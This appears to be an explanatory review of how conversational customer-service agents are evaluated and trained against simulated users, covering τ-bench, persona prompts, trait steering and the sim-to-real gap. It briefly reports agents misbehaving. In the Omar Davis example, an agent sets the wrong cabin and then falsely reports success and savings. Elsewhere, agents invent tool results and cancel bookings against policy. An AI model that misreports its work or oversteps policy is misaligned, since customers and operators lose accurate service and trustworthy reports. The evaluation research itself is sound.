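# Training AI agents on stress tests with simulated users

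## Agents, simulated users and the training loop

Conversational AI agents are language models that talk with a user and act through tools, for instance by changing a booking in a database. Before deploying an agent, developers want to know how it copes with customers who are impatient, confused or unwilling to give information. Human testers are slow and expensive, so developers usually have a second language model, the simulated user, play the customer. A stress test keeps the task fixed and makes the simulated user harder to deal with.

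Developers can train an agent on the conversations, good and bad, that its stress tests produce. They hope this will make the agent better at handling difficult people, but it may only make the agent better at handling the particular language model that plays them.

### One exchange request, from start to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) sets out the design that much of the later work reuses. Tau stands for "tool-agent-user", and the benchmark comes from Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents. Half of the benchmark is set at an airline and the other half in a fictional shop, whose database holds 500 customers, 50 product types and 1,000 orders. In the shop, the agent has fifteen tools, seven of which can change the database, and must follow a written policy.

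In one retail task, the simulated user plays Yusuf Rossi, who has received an order and wants to exchange the keyboard for one with clicky switches and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with coloured lighting, he will take one with no backlight. He likes detail and wants everything settled at once. The agent sees neither this instruction nor the answer key, which is a single exchange call covering both items. It does see the policy, which allows only one call to the exchange tool, so it has to collect all the items first.

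The simulated user asked about "a couple of exchanges", declined to give an email address, and offered a name and zip code instead. The agent, running on the 2024 model gpt-4o, found the account and asked for the details of the items. The simulated user began with the keyboard. The agent searched the catalogue, found the preferred model out of stock, and offered two others. The simulated user chose the one without a backlight, and the agent called the exchange tool for the keyboard alone. That call changed the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". The simulated user brought up the thermostat only after that. The agent found the right one, got the simulated user's approval, and called the tool again, but received an error because the tool accepts only delivered orders. The agent then passed the case to a human.

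Rossi got only one of the two exchanges, and the agent failed the task. It should have realized from the word "couple" that there was a second item. But the order of the information mattered too, and the same agent might well have made both exchanges for a user who named both items in the first message. Yao and colleagues concede that the simulated user approved the first exchange without knowing the one-call rule, but they reply, fairly, that real customers don't know a shop's rules either.

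### What the score measures

Once the conversation ends, a program computes a reward:

r = r_action × r_output

Both factors are 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the final database is identical to the one that the answer key produces. The second is 1 if the agent's messages contain every piece of information the task requires, such as the amount of a refund. The agent may take any route through the conversation, and nobody has to grade the prose, but this works only if each task has exactly one correct outcome. Yao and colleagues rewrote the instructions until they found no ambiguity, and ran every retail task more than 40 times to check for any they had missed.

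Sometimes the correct outcome is for the agent to leave the database unchanged. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) describes a customer who asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation that policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent cancels anyway, and the conversation ends pleasantly. A database check fails this episode, but a language model judging the transcript passes it. Im ran 2,160 conversations on τ²-bench, the 2025 successor to τ-bench. The judge gave the same verdict twice 98.2% of the time, but its verdicts matched the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2% of cases. Of the 11 forbidden changes that human annotators confirmed, the judge passed 10 or 11, and a stronger judge passed 6.

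The database check also misses policy violations that leave the correct records, so training on this reward alone does not discourage them. For example, an agent might issue a return without first asking the customer to confirm. Im cites a study of the airline tasks in which 8 to 17% of state-changing calls violated policy even though the final database matched.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, used only 26 of the 50 original airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. In March 2026 Sierra released *τ³-Bench*, which corrects many tasks and adds banking and voice. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that 29 of the 50 airline tasks have changed substantively since June 2025, while the wording of the airline policy has stayed the same. The scoring has also changed.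 According to *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026), 112 retail tasks now combine the database check with statements for a language model to judge, although only 40 of those tasks contain any such statements. A before-and-after comparison of an agent therefore means little unless both scores come from the same release.

High scores on the older tasks are also now a weak sign of how well an agent will handle new ones. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) reports that Gemini-3-flash scored 0.82 to 0.94 in all but one setting on a corrected τ²-bench, but only 0.28 to 0.61 on newly generated tasks in the same domains.

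### The user as part of the environment

In reinforcement learning, the environment is everything that the agent deals with but does not control. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, describe it as a partially observable Markov decision process. Behind the long name is a simple cycle. The world is in some state, the agent acts, the state changes (perhaps with some randomness), and the agent receives an observation that reveals only part of the new state. A reward function scores what happens. Since the agent cannot look at the state directly, it has to choose each action from the history so far:

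a_t ~ π(· | h_t)

Here h_t is everything the agent has seen and done up to step t, and π, the policy in the mathematical sense, gives the probability of each possible next action. (The shop's written policy is a different thing with the same name.)

In the Rossi task, the state includes the shop's database, the simulated user's secret instruction and the conversation so far. The agent can act on it by calling a tool or sending the user a message. Tool calls have predictable results because ordinary code computes them, but the simulator samples the user's replies, so the same question can get a different answer on another run. When the agent asked which items Rossi wanted to exchange, the reply determined what the agent knew when it called the tool. The order record listed the thermostat, but Rossi's wish to exchange it and his fallback choice of keyboard were only in the instruction until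 the simulated user mentioned them. The agent therefore has to get the user to reveal such details as part of its job.

Changing the simulator therefore changes the environment, even if every task, tool and rule stays the same. An agent starts to overfit to a simulator when it learns what works on that simulator, including how to respond to any habits that real people don't share (simulator artefacts).

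*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) gives the simulated user more to do. In its telecom domain, the user has a mock phone with 30 tools of its own. The agent can switch on roaming in the phone company's system, but only the user can turn off airplane mode. The formal model becomes a decentralised version of the same process, in which two players each see part of the state, take turns acting on it and share one reward.

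This design lets the experimenters remove the user. In one condition, the agent received a written ticket describing the problem and controlled all the tools, including the phone's. When it had to guide a user through the same problems instead, success on a single try fell by 18% for gpt-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Both models are old now and the size of the drop will have changed, but the comparison still measures how much of the difficulty comes from working through another party, which a success rate alone does not.

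Barres and colleagues also added personas, short descriptions of the user, to the telecom tasks. One is a patient 41-year-old office administrator. Another is a 64-year-old retired librarian who gets flustered and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do better with the administrator. They did about as badly with no persona as with the librarian, or worse, so a simulator without a persona is not a neutral or easy baseline.

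Simulated users also make mistakes. Annotators who read 100 airline conversations found simulator errors in 47 of them, including 13 with critical errors that made the task impossible to complete. The telecom simulator did better, with errors in 8 of 50 conversations and critical errors in 3. Barres and colleagues attribute this to the user's phone, because its actual state limits what the user can plausibly report. An agent that scores zero after a critical error is penalized for the simulated user's mistake.

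### Two ways to train on conversations

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on example conversations judged to be good. At each point where the agent speaks or calls a tool, training raises the probability of the words in the example, given everything that came before. A stronger "teacher" model often writes the examples. *MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) began with about two thousand synthetic conversations from nine scenarios, which human experts and another language model had checked. The method is simple and gives an agent basic skills quickly. But the examples are fixed, so if the agent would have asked a different question from the one in the example, the data contain no reply to it.

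Reinforcement learning has the agent hold the conversation itself, then adjusts the agent according to the result. The agent attempts a task several times. Each attempt, called a rollout, is one complete conversation with its tool calls, and each rollout receives a reward. Training then makes the agent's choices in the better rollouts more likely and those in the worse ones less likely. GRPO, a common algorithm, compares rollouts of the same task with each other. Zhao and colleagues put a simulated user inside this process and excluded the user's messages and the tool results from the training signal, so that the agent learns to respond to them rather than write them. If three of eight rollouts of the Rossi task collect both items before the exchange, the update favours what the agent did in those three, including the useful question "is there anything else in this order?" and any phrasing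 that happens to make this one simulator talkative.

### Capability, reliability and robustness

An agent can be good at a task in several senses, and training may improve one without improving the others. For example, an agent might solve a task in six of eight attempts with a cooperative simulated user.

Capability means the agent can succeed at a task at least once. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If an agent fails two of eight attempts, any four of those eight must include a success, so its estimated pass@4 is 100%.

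Reliability means that it succeeds on repeated tries. For this Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts work. With c successes in n attempts, the estimate for one task is

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n; the benchmark then averages over tasks. For this agent pass^4 is 15/70, or about 21%. That is a sharp fall from 75% on a single try, and real agents show it too: in 2024 gpt-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try but had less than a 25% chance of solving the same task eight times running. A company that serves thousands of customers cares about the second number. Newer models have not closed this gap as fast as their average scores might suggest. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models with release dates from early 2024 to mid-2026 and found moderate gains in overall reliability on τ-bench,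 and barely any on a second benchmark of general assistant tasks.

An agent is robust if it still succeeds when the user's behaviour changes. If the same agent solves the task in six of eight attempts with the original user but only three of eight once the user turns impatient, it has kept half of its success rate. Eight attempts with each user are far too few to rule out luck, so a real comparison needs many tasks. Rabanser and colleagues use the same kind of ratio, capped at 1, for tool faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Most of their models coped well with the faults and the formats, but rewording still separated good models from bad, even though it sounds like the mildest of these changes. The ratio should be reported with the raw success rates, since an agent that solves 10% of tasks with every kind of user would score a perfect 1.

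Rabanser and colleagues treat robustness as one component of reliability. For stress tests, it helps to distinguish the two terms, because repeating a conversation with the same user is a different experiment from changing the user.

### The loop in four steps

The developer first tests the agent against varied users, keeping the task, tools and policy the same and changing how the user behaves. Rossi, for example, might lose patience over the identity check, or forget the thermostat until someone asks. One ready-made set of such tests is τ-trait, which has 218 tasks in four domains. *CAST* (2026) uses it alongside τ-bench.

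Next the developer finds the failures and works out which ones the agent caused, to avoid training it to fix faults it doesn't have. Yao and colleagues read 40 failed retail conversations and traced 4 to typos or ambiguities in the user's instruction. The agent caused the other 36. Over half of those involved a wrong tool argument or wrong information, a quarter were wrong decisions like the early keyboard exchange, and most of the rest left part of a request undone. Failures can also occur because the simulator contradicts its own instruction.

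The developer can then collect or write better conversations for the situations that went wrong and fine-tune the agent on them, or add the difficult simulated users to the reinforcement learning environment. Many projects fine-tune first and then use reinforcement learning, as Zhao and colleagues did.

Finally, the developer tests the agent again with simulated users that played no part in training. New personas on the old simulator make a weak test, because the same model still writes every user message. A held-out simulator, built on a different model and used only for testing, makes a stronger one. The test should also include new tasks, since the agent may have learned the answers to the old ones. If success rises with the training simulator but stays flat with the held-out one, the agent has probably learned behavior that works only on the training simulator. A rise with both is better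 evidence of a real skill, but the held-out simulator is still a language model. Only tests with people can measure the remaining difference, called the sim-to-real gap.

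## How testers vary the behaviour of simulated users

To test how an agent handles different users, testers need simulated users who differ in manner but want the same thing. Testers can describe the manner in the simulator's prompt, add separate modules that interfere with its messages, or alter the underlying model's internal activations while it writes. The choice matters because the simulated user has to stay in character without making the task impossible. If it stops being impatient after three messages, testers learn little about how the agent handles impatience. But no agent could complete the task if the user is so impatient that it never gives its order number.

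### Persona prompts

The easiest method is to add a few sentences about the user's character to the prompt. *ECom-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of customer support for online shops, creates eight kinds of user this way, each calm or angry, patient or impatient, and clear or vague. The agent, GPT-4o, solved 58.3% of tasks on a single try with the calm, patient and clear user, and 40.0% with the angry, impatient and vague one. Anger alone lowered its score by only 3 points, impatience by 10 and vagueness by 13.

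The chance of solving a task three times in a row fell from 30% to 10%, but the experiment had only 20 tasks, so this was a drop from six tasks to two. The developers also picked those 20 because personas affected them strongly, so a random selection would probably show a smaller drop.

*AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) gives each simulated user five scores between 0 and 1, one for each of the "Big Five" personality dimensions from psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The simulator receives only a prompt, so a program turns each score into words on a five-level scale. An agreeableness below 0.2, for example, becomes "competitive, skeptical, challenging". With the scores, the tester can draw hundreds of users from a chosen distribution, such as one with mostly disagreeable users, and calculate how similar any two of them are.

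Agarwal and colleagues tried four such personas on five tasks with a customer-support agent running on gpt-5.2. Completing a payment took three turns with the impatient user. With the anxious user, who kept asking for clarification, it used up all fifteen turns that the test allowed. A language model judging the transcripts failed two of the 19 combinations they ran, both on fetching recent transactions, with the impatient and the aggressive user. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that personality predicts failure in the judge's eyes. But when they reran the impatient combination 16 times and checked whether the agent had reached the goal, it succeeded every time. (The reruns also used a stronger model to play the user, which may have helped.)

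Another of their results shows how easily small samples exaggerate the effect of a persona. On a refund check, the estimated chance of eight successes in a row ranged from 0.23 to 0.50 between personas. With 16 runs per persona, those estimates correspond to 14 and 15 successes, a difference of one conversation.

### Modules for difficult behaviour

When testers prompt a model to act impatient, they don't control when it does so or how strongly. Shim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, control both by adding a separate mechanism for each of four kinds of behaviour to a cooperative simulator. They drew these behaviours from marketing research and logs of real chatbot conversations.

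A language model gives users who want unavailable services three extra requests that the agent's tools cannot fulfil, such as a window seat on a train when the booking tool has no seat option. Tangential users chat about something unrelated and complain if the agent ignores it. Impatient users start out polite, but become more likely to have an outburst each time the agent reports a failure or still hasn't finished despite having all the information it needs. After the first outburst they stay cynical until the end. Users with incomplete utterances write fragments like "Book train, 2" or send a message halfway through a sentence.

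The impatience module responds to what the agent does, so the simulated user may never get angry at an agent that works quickly. This seems more realistic than a persona who is furious from the first message.

Shim and colleagues tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and 89 booking tasks from an older dialogue dataset, MultiWOZ. Chatty users lowered success rates the most, by an average of 29.1% relative to the rates with cooperative users. Impatient users barely affected GPT-4.1-mini's success rate on τ-bench (45.5% to 45.1%), but Llama-3.1-70b's fell from 62.6% to 47.5% on MultiWOZ. All the agents apologised far more to impatient users, which left fewer of the 30 steps allowed per conversation for the task itself. When users requested unavailable services, Qwen3-235b invented tool results much more often.

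Shim and colleagues also used a prompt alone to produce the same behaviours, two at a time, and compared the results with those from the modules. GPT-4.1-mini solved 87.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks when the prompt produced tangents and incomplete messages, but 76.1% when the modules did. The modular users were harder in five of the six combinations on MultiWOZ, and nine human annotators found them more realistic in about 70% of comparisons. An agent that does well with prompted users may therefore have faced only mild versions of the behaviours.

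### TraitBasis, step by step

*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) presents TraitBasis, a method that changes the simulator's internal state instead of describing a trait to it or building extra components around it. TraitBasis covers four traits: impatience, confusion, scepticism and incoherence.

A language model passes each token (a word or part of one) through a stack of layers. At each layer, it represents the token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation. TraitBasis relies on the assumption that a trait corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states, and that moving a hidden state in the direction for impatience makes the model's text more impatient.

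To find the direction, the tester prepares four pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt with the same intent, but one is impatient and the other isn't. A person can write them by hand. The model then processes each reply, and the tester averages the hidden states at layer z over all L_i tokens of conversation i:

P_i = (1/L_i) Σ_t h_{i,t}

This gives one list of numbers per reply. The tester subtracts the patient reply's list from the impatient reply's and averages the four differences:

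P_T = (1/4) Σ_i (P_{i,pos} − P_{i,neg})

The subtraction removes what the two replies share, such as the topic. Averaging across pairs reduces the effect of chance differences, such as an impatient reply that happens to be shorter than its partner. He et al. found that one pair was not enough and that using more than four brought no further improvement.

While the simulator writes, the method adds the trait vector to the hidden state:

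h ← h + αP

The number α sets the strength of the steering. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for impatient replies and (1, 1) for patient ones. The trait vector would be (2, 0). With α = 0.5, steering would change a hidden state of (4, 7) to (5, 7). The second number would stay the same because its average is the same for both kinds of reply. Steering doesn't change the model's weights, so testers can turn a trait up or down without retraining.

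Every layer of the model has its own version of the trait vector, and some work better than others. He et al. generated ten-turn conversations with steering at each layer, and five annotators chose the layer where the trait came through most clearly. To mix traits, the researchers multiply each trait's vector by the desired strength and add the results. For a moderately impatient, very sceptical user, they add a small multiple of the impatience vector to a large multiple of the scepticism vector.

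All of this requires access to the model's internals. He and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and checked that it could play a usable customer without steering. With GPT-4o as the agent, 60.4% of retail tasks were solved when GPT-4o also played the user and 55.0% when Llama did. In telecom, the agent solved 44% with GPT-4o as the user and 55% with Llama. He and colleagues call the two simulators comparable, though the 11-point gap in telecom is as large as many of the effects that stress tests look for.

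### Do the traits last, and do they mix?

He and colleagues compared TraitBasis with a prompted GPT-4.1, full fine-tuning of Llama on about 13,000 labelled examples, and LoRA fine-tuning, which trained a small add-on for each trait. Each method produced 240 ten-turn conversations, and every method except LoRA also produced shorter ones that combined two traits. At least three human annotators and Claude Sonnet 4 judged each item. The table gives percentages.

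| Method | More intense user identified (humans) | Trait fades (humans) | Trait escalates (humans) | Both mixed traits identified (humans) | Both mixed traits identified (Claude) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 75.0 | 94.3 | 4.4 | 37.9 | 70.4 |
| Full fine-tuning | 95.0 | 65.7 | 29.4 | 51.9 | 54.4 |
| LoRA | 68.8 | 86.0 | 9.6 | – | – |
| TraitBasis | 97.5 | 22.9 | 52.4 | 62.5 | 21.7 |

The biggest difference between prompting and steering is how much the trait fades. Annotators compared the first four user messages of each conversation with the last four and found that the trait had weakened in 94.3% of the prompted conversations. This is probably because an instruction at the start of a conversation loses influence as the conversation grows, whereas steering is applied at every token. Fading matters for stress tests because the decisive tool call often comes late, when a prompted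 user may have become much easier to deal with.

TraitBasis doesn't hold a trait steady, though. The intensity stayed the same in only 24.8% of its conversations and rose in 52.4%. He and colleagues count escalation as realistic, which is fair for a customer who isn't getting help, but a tester who asked for medium impatience may end up measuring the effect of stronger impatience. TraitBasis also had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on Qwen3-8B than on Llama. On Qwen3-8B, the trait faded in most conversations with either method, 62.6% with TraitBasis and 72.6% with fine-tuning.

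Annotators also tended to find the steered users more realistic. Their ratings imply that they would prefer TraitBasis to prompting 63% of the time and to full fine-tuning 59% of the time, though Claude's ratings slightly favoured fine-tuning. The human result is harder to interpret because the prompted users ran on a different model from the steered ones, and human annotators had already helped to choose the layers for TraitBasis. The ratings also don't show whether the steered users behave like real customers, which would require a comparison with people.

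When simulated users had mixed traits, humans recognised both traits most often in TraitBasis conversations and least often in prompted ones. Claude ranked the methods in the reverse order, so a team that relied on Claude alone would have chosen prompting. He and colleagues argue that this is because Claude favours keywords, and a prompted user tends to use stock phrases that make a trait obvious, while a steered user shows it less explicitly. They treat the human judgements as correct, which seems right for a method meant to imitate people.

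The results for individual pairs are less consistent. With a prompt for both impatience and incoherence, annotators detected impatience in every conversation and incoherence in 2.5%. With TraitBasis, the figures were 95% and 42.5%, which is better but not the balanced blend that He and colleagues claim for all pairs. Full fine-tuning was more balanced for this pair, at 75% and 52.5%.

*AgentPersonaBench* (2026) scores a single trait as held or violated, then counts how many of several traits hold at once in one piece of work. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026), which studies simulated users of recommender systems, argues that evaluators usually report overall satisfaction, which hides whether each trait affected only what it was meant to affect.

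### How much the agents lost

τ-Trait applies these steered users to the airline and retail tasks of τ-bench and to 35 new tasks in telecom and telehealth. The next table gives the change in success for each agent that He and colleagues tested, in per cent of its success with the unsteered user.

| Domain | Agent | Impatience | Confusion | Scepticism | Incoherence | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
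| Airline | GLM-4.5 | −12.8 | −16.9 | −11.0 | −12.2 | −13.2 |
| Airline | GPT-4o | −4.4 | −5.0 | −6.7 | −6.7 | −5.7 |
| Airline | Kimi K2 | −6.2 | −9.5 | −11.8 | −7.1 | −8.7 |
| Airline | GPT-5 | −22.5 | −19.2 | −22.5 | −17.5 | −20.4 |
| Retail | GLM-4.5 | −2.6 | −5.4 | +0.2 | −0.5 | −2.1 |
| Retail | GPT-4o | −25.9 | −34.2 | −29.2 | −22.9 | −28.1 |
| Retail | Kimi K2 | −31.2 | −45.7 | −21.9 | −21.4 | −30.0 |
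| Retail | GPT-5 | −62.6 | −44.1 | −23.3 | −28.3 | −39.6 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GLM-4.5 | −3.9 | −16.8 | +0.8 | −2.3 | −5.5 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-4o | −16.9 | −14.0 | −11.5 | −8.7 | −12.8 |
| Telecom and telehealth | Kimi K2 | −14.7 | −18.1 | −11.4 | −4.5 | −12.2 |
| Telecom and telehealth | GPT-5 | −11.5 | −30.0 | −24.5 | −13.5 | −19.9 |

These are relative changes, so they look larger than the same losses in percentage points. If GPT-4o started from its 55.0% in retail, the 25.9% loss with impatient users lowered its score to about 41%, a drop of 14 points. The table also doesn't show which agent did best with difficult users in absolute terms.

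User confusion caused the largest loss in seven of the twelve rows. GPT-5, the newest agent in the test, had the largest average loss in every domain, while GLM-4.5 lost almost nothing in retail. So newer models are not automatically more robust, although many individual cells are too noisy to support a ranking. For example, three runs of the 35 telecom and telehealth tasks make 105 conversations. If the runs are independent and an agent solves about half the conversations, chance alone would typically move the relative change by around 14%.

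Summaries of the paper quote different average losses because the abstract first gave a range of 2–30% and later 4–20%. The row averages in the table above run from 2.1% to 39.6%, so neither range covers them all, though the older one fits the three agents other than GPT-5. The text also gives the worst loss as 46%, but GPT-5's loss with impatient retail customers was 62.6%.

He and colleagues also used steered models to reword 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model calls the right tools with the right arguments. Success fell by 56% for GPT-4o and 66% for Kimi K2, again in relative terms. These losses are harder to interpret than those on τ-Trait because even a perfect agent could produce the wrong call if the small Llama model dropped or garbled a detail while rewording a request.

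The τ-Trait paper contains no results for models released in 2026. Jagannathan and Mirchandani (2026) tested one, Claude Opus 4.6, along with Qwen 3.5 and CodeGemma, in *Impact of User Tonalities on Coding AI Model Performance and Behavior*. They varied the tone of coding requests and found that sarcasm lowered average correctness by 9.0%. But their experiment had no simulated customer or shop database, so it doesn't show whether current agents' performance would still drop as much on τ-Trait.

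### A hard user or an impossible task?

A failed stress test counts against the agent only if a better agent could have succeeded with the same user. τ-Trait's published example shows how hard this can be to judge. The customer, Omar Davis, wants to downgrade all his business-class flights to economy and find out the total savings. With the ordinary simulated user, the agent (Kimi K2) found five bookings, asked for confirmation and completed the task.

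The sceptical version of Davis asked why he should bother giving any details. The agent asked for his user ID and reservation ID, and mistakenly referred to an "upgrade". Davis snapped that he had said downgrade, and gave his user ID while complaining about the rest. Later the agent called the tool to update one booking but set the cabin to "business", so the booking stayed in business class. It then told Davis that the cabin was now economy and that he had saved $6,594. The simulated user ended the conversation at that point, leaving the other four bookings unchanged.

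He and colleagues blame a lack of persistence, since the user was willing to give information if the agent kept asking. That is part of the problem, but entering the wrong cabin is a plainer mistake. Davis had said what he wanted, and scepticism does not explain why the agent entered the opposite and then reported success. The agent could also have used the user ID to look up the other bookings itself, as it did with the ordinary user. It is harder to say whether the agent or the simulated user was at fault for the early ending. The simulated user left before getting what its instruction asked for, but the agent had just announced that the change was complete, and a real customer might have believed it too.

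In the paper's opening illustration, an impatient customer finds a family plan on her bill, shouts that she never subscribed to it, and demands a human. The agent opens a support ticket, which counts as a failure because in the successful version the agent removes the plan. The customer's impatience has changed what she asks for, but the criterion for success is the same, even though many companies would want their agent to transfer a customer who insists on a human.

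Shim and colleagues guard against some of these problems with a goal-alignment check. They split the simulated user's goal into pieces of information, and a tracker records which ones the user has conveyed. If the user tries to end the conversation early, the tracker makes it deliver the rest. When a message breaks off halfway, the tracker marks the missing part as unsent so that the user says it again. A second module stops the user from leaving while the agent still needs a confirmation. After the conversation, GPT-4o-mini checks whether the user conveyed everything the task requires, and if not, the conversation starts over.

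On τ-bench, users with two difficult behaviours at once passed this check on the first attempt, conveying everything, in 93.8 to 99.5% of conversations, compared with 97.5% for cooperative users. GPT-4.1-mini's success rate still fell from 45.5% to between 33.8% and 40.9%, so withheld information can't account for the losses. Unavailable-service users also leave the original task possible, because only their extra requests are impossible. For example, an agent that declines a request for a window seat can still book the train.

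The check covers whether the simulated user gave the information, but not when. The Rossi conversation would pass, even though the user mentioned the thermostat after the agent had already used its only exchange call. The tracker also makes the user give every detail eventually, so the agent doesn't have to draw the details out, which Kimi K2 struggled to do with Davis. To measure that skill, a tester needs a simulated user who gives information only when asked.

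Shim and colleagues also removed eight τ-bench tasks in which the correct outcome is to transfer the user to a human. Agents transferred difficult users far too readily, and on these tasks an agent that gave up in this way would have been scored as successful.

He et al. describe no comparable check for τ-Trait. They evaluate realism, intensity, stability and mixing, but not whether the steered user still conveys what the task needs. The simulator may therefore have caused some of the losses in the table. Finding out how many would require reading the failed conversations or running an alignment check on them.

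### Searching for failures at lower cost

Testing with difficult users takes many conversations, because each trait multiplies the number needed and rare failures need many runs to appear. Most of those runs begin with nearly the same greetings and identity checks. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor, 2026) describes DIVERT, a method that avoids repeating this opening. DIVERT saves the complete state before each user message, including the database and the agent's memory, so that it can return to that point later.

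After a few ordinary conversations, DIVERT has a language model read one of them and pick the user message whose replacement would change the agent's behaviour most. A model then writes three alternatives that should keep the user's goal. DIVERT turns each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and uses these lists to choose the alternative least similar to the original. It then restores the saved state, inserts the new message and lets the conversation continue.

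In one airline conversation, the simulated customer could not prove that he had insurance, and the agent correctly refused to cancel the booking. DIVERT returned to an earlier point in the conversation and had him supply an insurance confirmation number. This time the agent cancelled the booking, even though the airline's records showed no insurance. This user is harder to handle, and perhaps dishonest, but the agent could still have completed the task correctly by trusting the records.

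With 12 conversations per task, ordinary testing found 13.6 failures per 100,000 tokens that the agent generated. Replacing four of the 12 with branches from saved states raised this to 16.2, and the number of tasks with at least one failure rose from 78 to 81. Branching at well-chosen points without new user messages used fewer tokens per failure but found failures in only 75 tasks, so the wider coverage came from the varied replies. The saving in tokens is modest but useful. In the airline domain, six full conversations per task used 1.1 million tokens and exposed failures in 40 tasks, while two full conversations plus branches used 1.0 million and exposed failures in 43.

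A tester can't use such a search to estimate how often an agent would fail with real customers, because DIVERT deliberately looks for replies that might make the agent fail, and customers don't choose their words that way. The simulated user may also be at fault for a failure. In the airline conversations, a language model judged that 25.3% of the branched user messages missed their intended purpose, compared with 28.1% of the ordinary simulator's. Nakash and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that branching does no harm, but a quarter is still a lot of messages to sort through before anyone uses the failures to correct an agent.

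Other projects search by evolving the persona descriptions and then train on the resulting conversations. He and colleagues suggest that TraitBasis could also be used in training, but they trained no agent, so their experiments do not show whether practice with steered users would reduce the losses.

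## How simulated users differ from real people

When an agent does badly with an impatient simulated user, testers learn that this user is hard to serve, but not whether real customers behave the same way. A simulated user can be easy or hard to serve, and realistic or unrealistic, in any combination. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had people and language models play the same τ-bench customers, and the resulting conversations include examples of all four combinations.

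One participant, who wanted to swap a luggage set for a red one, typed a name and zip code when the agent needed them, then mentioned not having the order number. A simulated user who wrote like this would be realistic and easy to serve. Another participant, returning an air purifier, was just as real but harder to serve. The name and zip code failed the identity check, so the participant sent a user ID, and later answered "I am not sure" when the agent asked which order it was. The return took eight turns.

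GPT-4o played the same air-purifier customer and needed only three messages. It wrote in full sentences, confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in a single message, and thanked the agent, which made it an unrealistically easy customer. UserLM-8B, a small model trained to write the user's side of a conversation, was a harder customer but also unrealistic. It sometimes opened by introducing itself as a customer service agent. The AI agent succeeded less often with UserLM-8B than with people, but it has little to gain from practising with simulated customers that confuse their role.

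### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States, aged 18 to 80, through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants. Each read a customer's instructions, chatted with an agent running on GPT-5.2, and then filled in a survey about it. Three separate groups each covered the same 165 airline and retail tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent.

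They compared the users' messages along four dimensions:

- Communication style includes the length and variety of messages, politeness, and bare acknowledgements such as "ok". Of people's messages, 29.0% had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. Some 15.3% of people's messages contained a polite expression, and 49.0% of GPT-4o's did.
- Information disclosure covers how much the user reveals and how early. UserLM-8B packed 4.8 identifiers, such as order numbers and email addresses, into an average message, while people used 2.6.
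- Clarification covers questions, pushback, and expressions of doubt or certainty.
- Error reaction covers frustration, accusations and changes of strategy.

Each dimension combines several measures. If a measure has the value M for the simulator and H for people, its score is

Dice = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o scores 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48, for politeness, where a perfect match scores 100. The formula depends only on the ratio of the two values, so rare behaviours count as much as common ones. For example, people asked for clarification in only 0.8% of their messages on 50 of the tasks, but a simulator that never asks still scores 0 on that measure.

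The User-Sim Index is the average of the four dimensions and two further scores. To compute the first, which compares outcomes, Zhou and colleagues sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty and, at each level, take the gap between the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. The average gap, weighted by the number of tasks, is the expected calibration error (ECE), and the score is 100 × (1 − ECE). The second score measures how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The top row of the table shows how well the groups of people match each other.

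| User | Style | Disclosure | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Survey | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.6 | 88.9 | 68.2 | 76.9 | 88.9 | 73.7 | 74.7 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 48.8 | 82.6 | 78.3 | 66.6 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.3 | 77.4 | 73.3 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
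| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.4 | 71.2 | 50.8 | 48.9 | 91.9 | 72.7 | 60.3 |
| HumanLM-opinion | 30.1 | 19.5 | 38.5 | 50.7 | 80.8 | 61.6 | 46.9 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 came closest to real people, though its lead over Gemini 2.0 Flash is within the variation between groups of people. Most simulators are weakest on style, where even the best, Qwen3-235B, scored only 60.8. More capable models are not reliably more realistic. Scores on the index rose from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5.1, but Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 13 points below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash.

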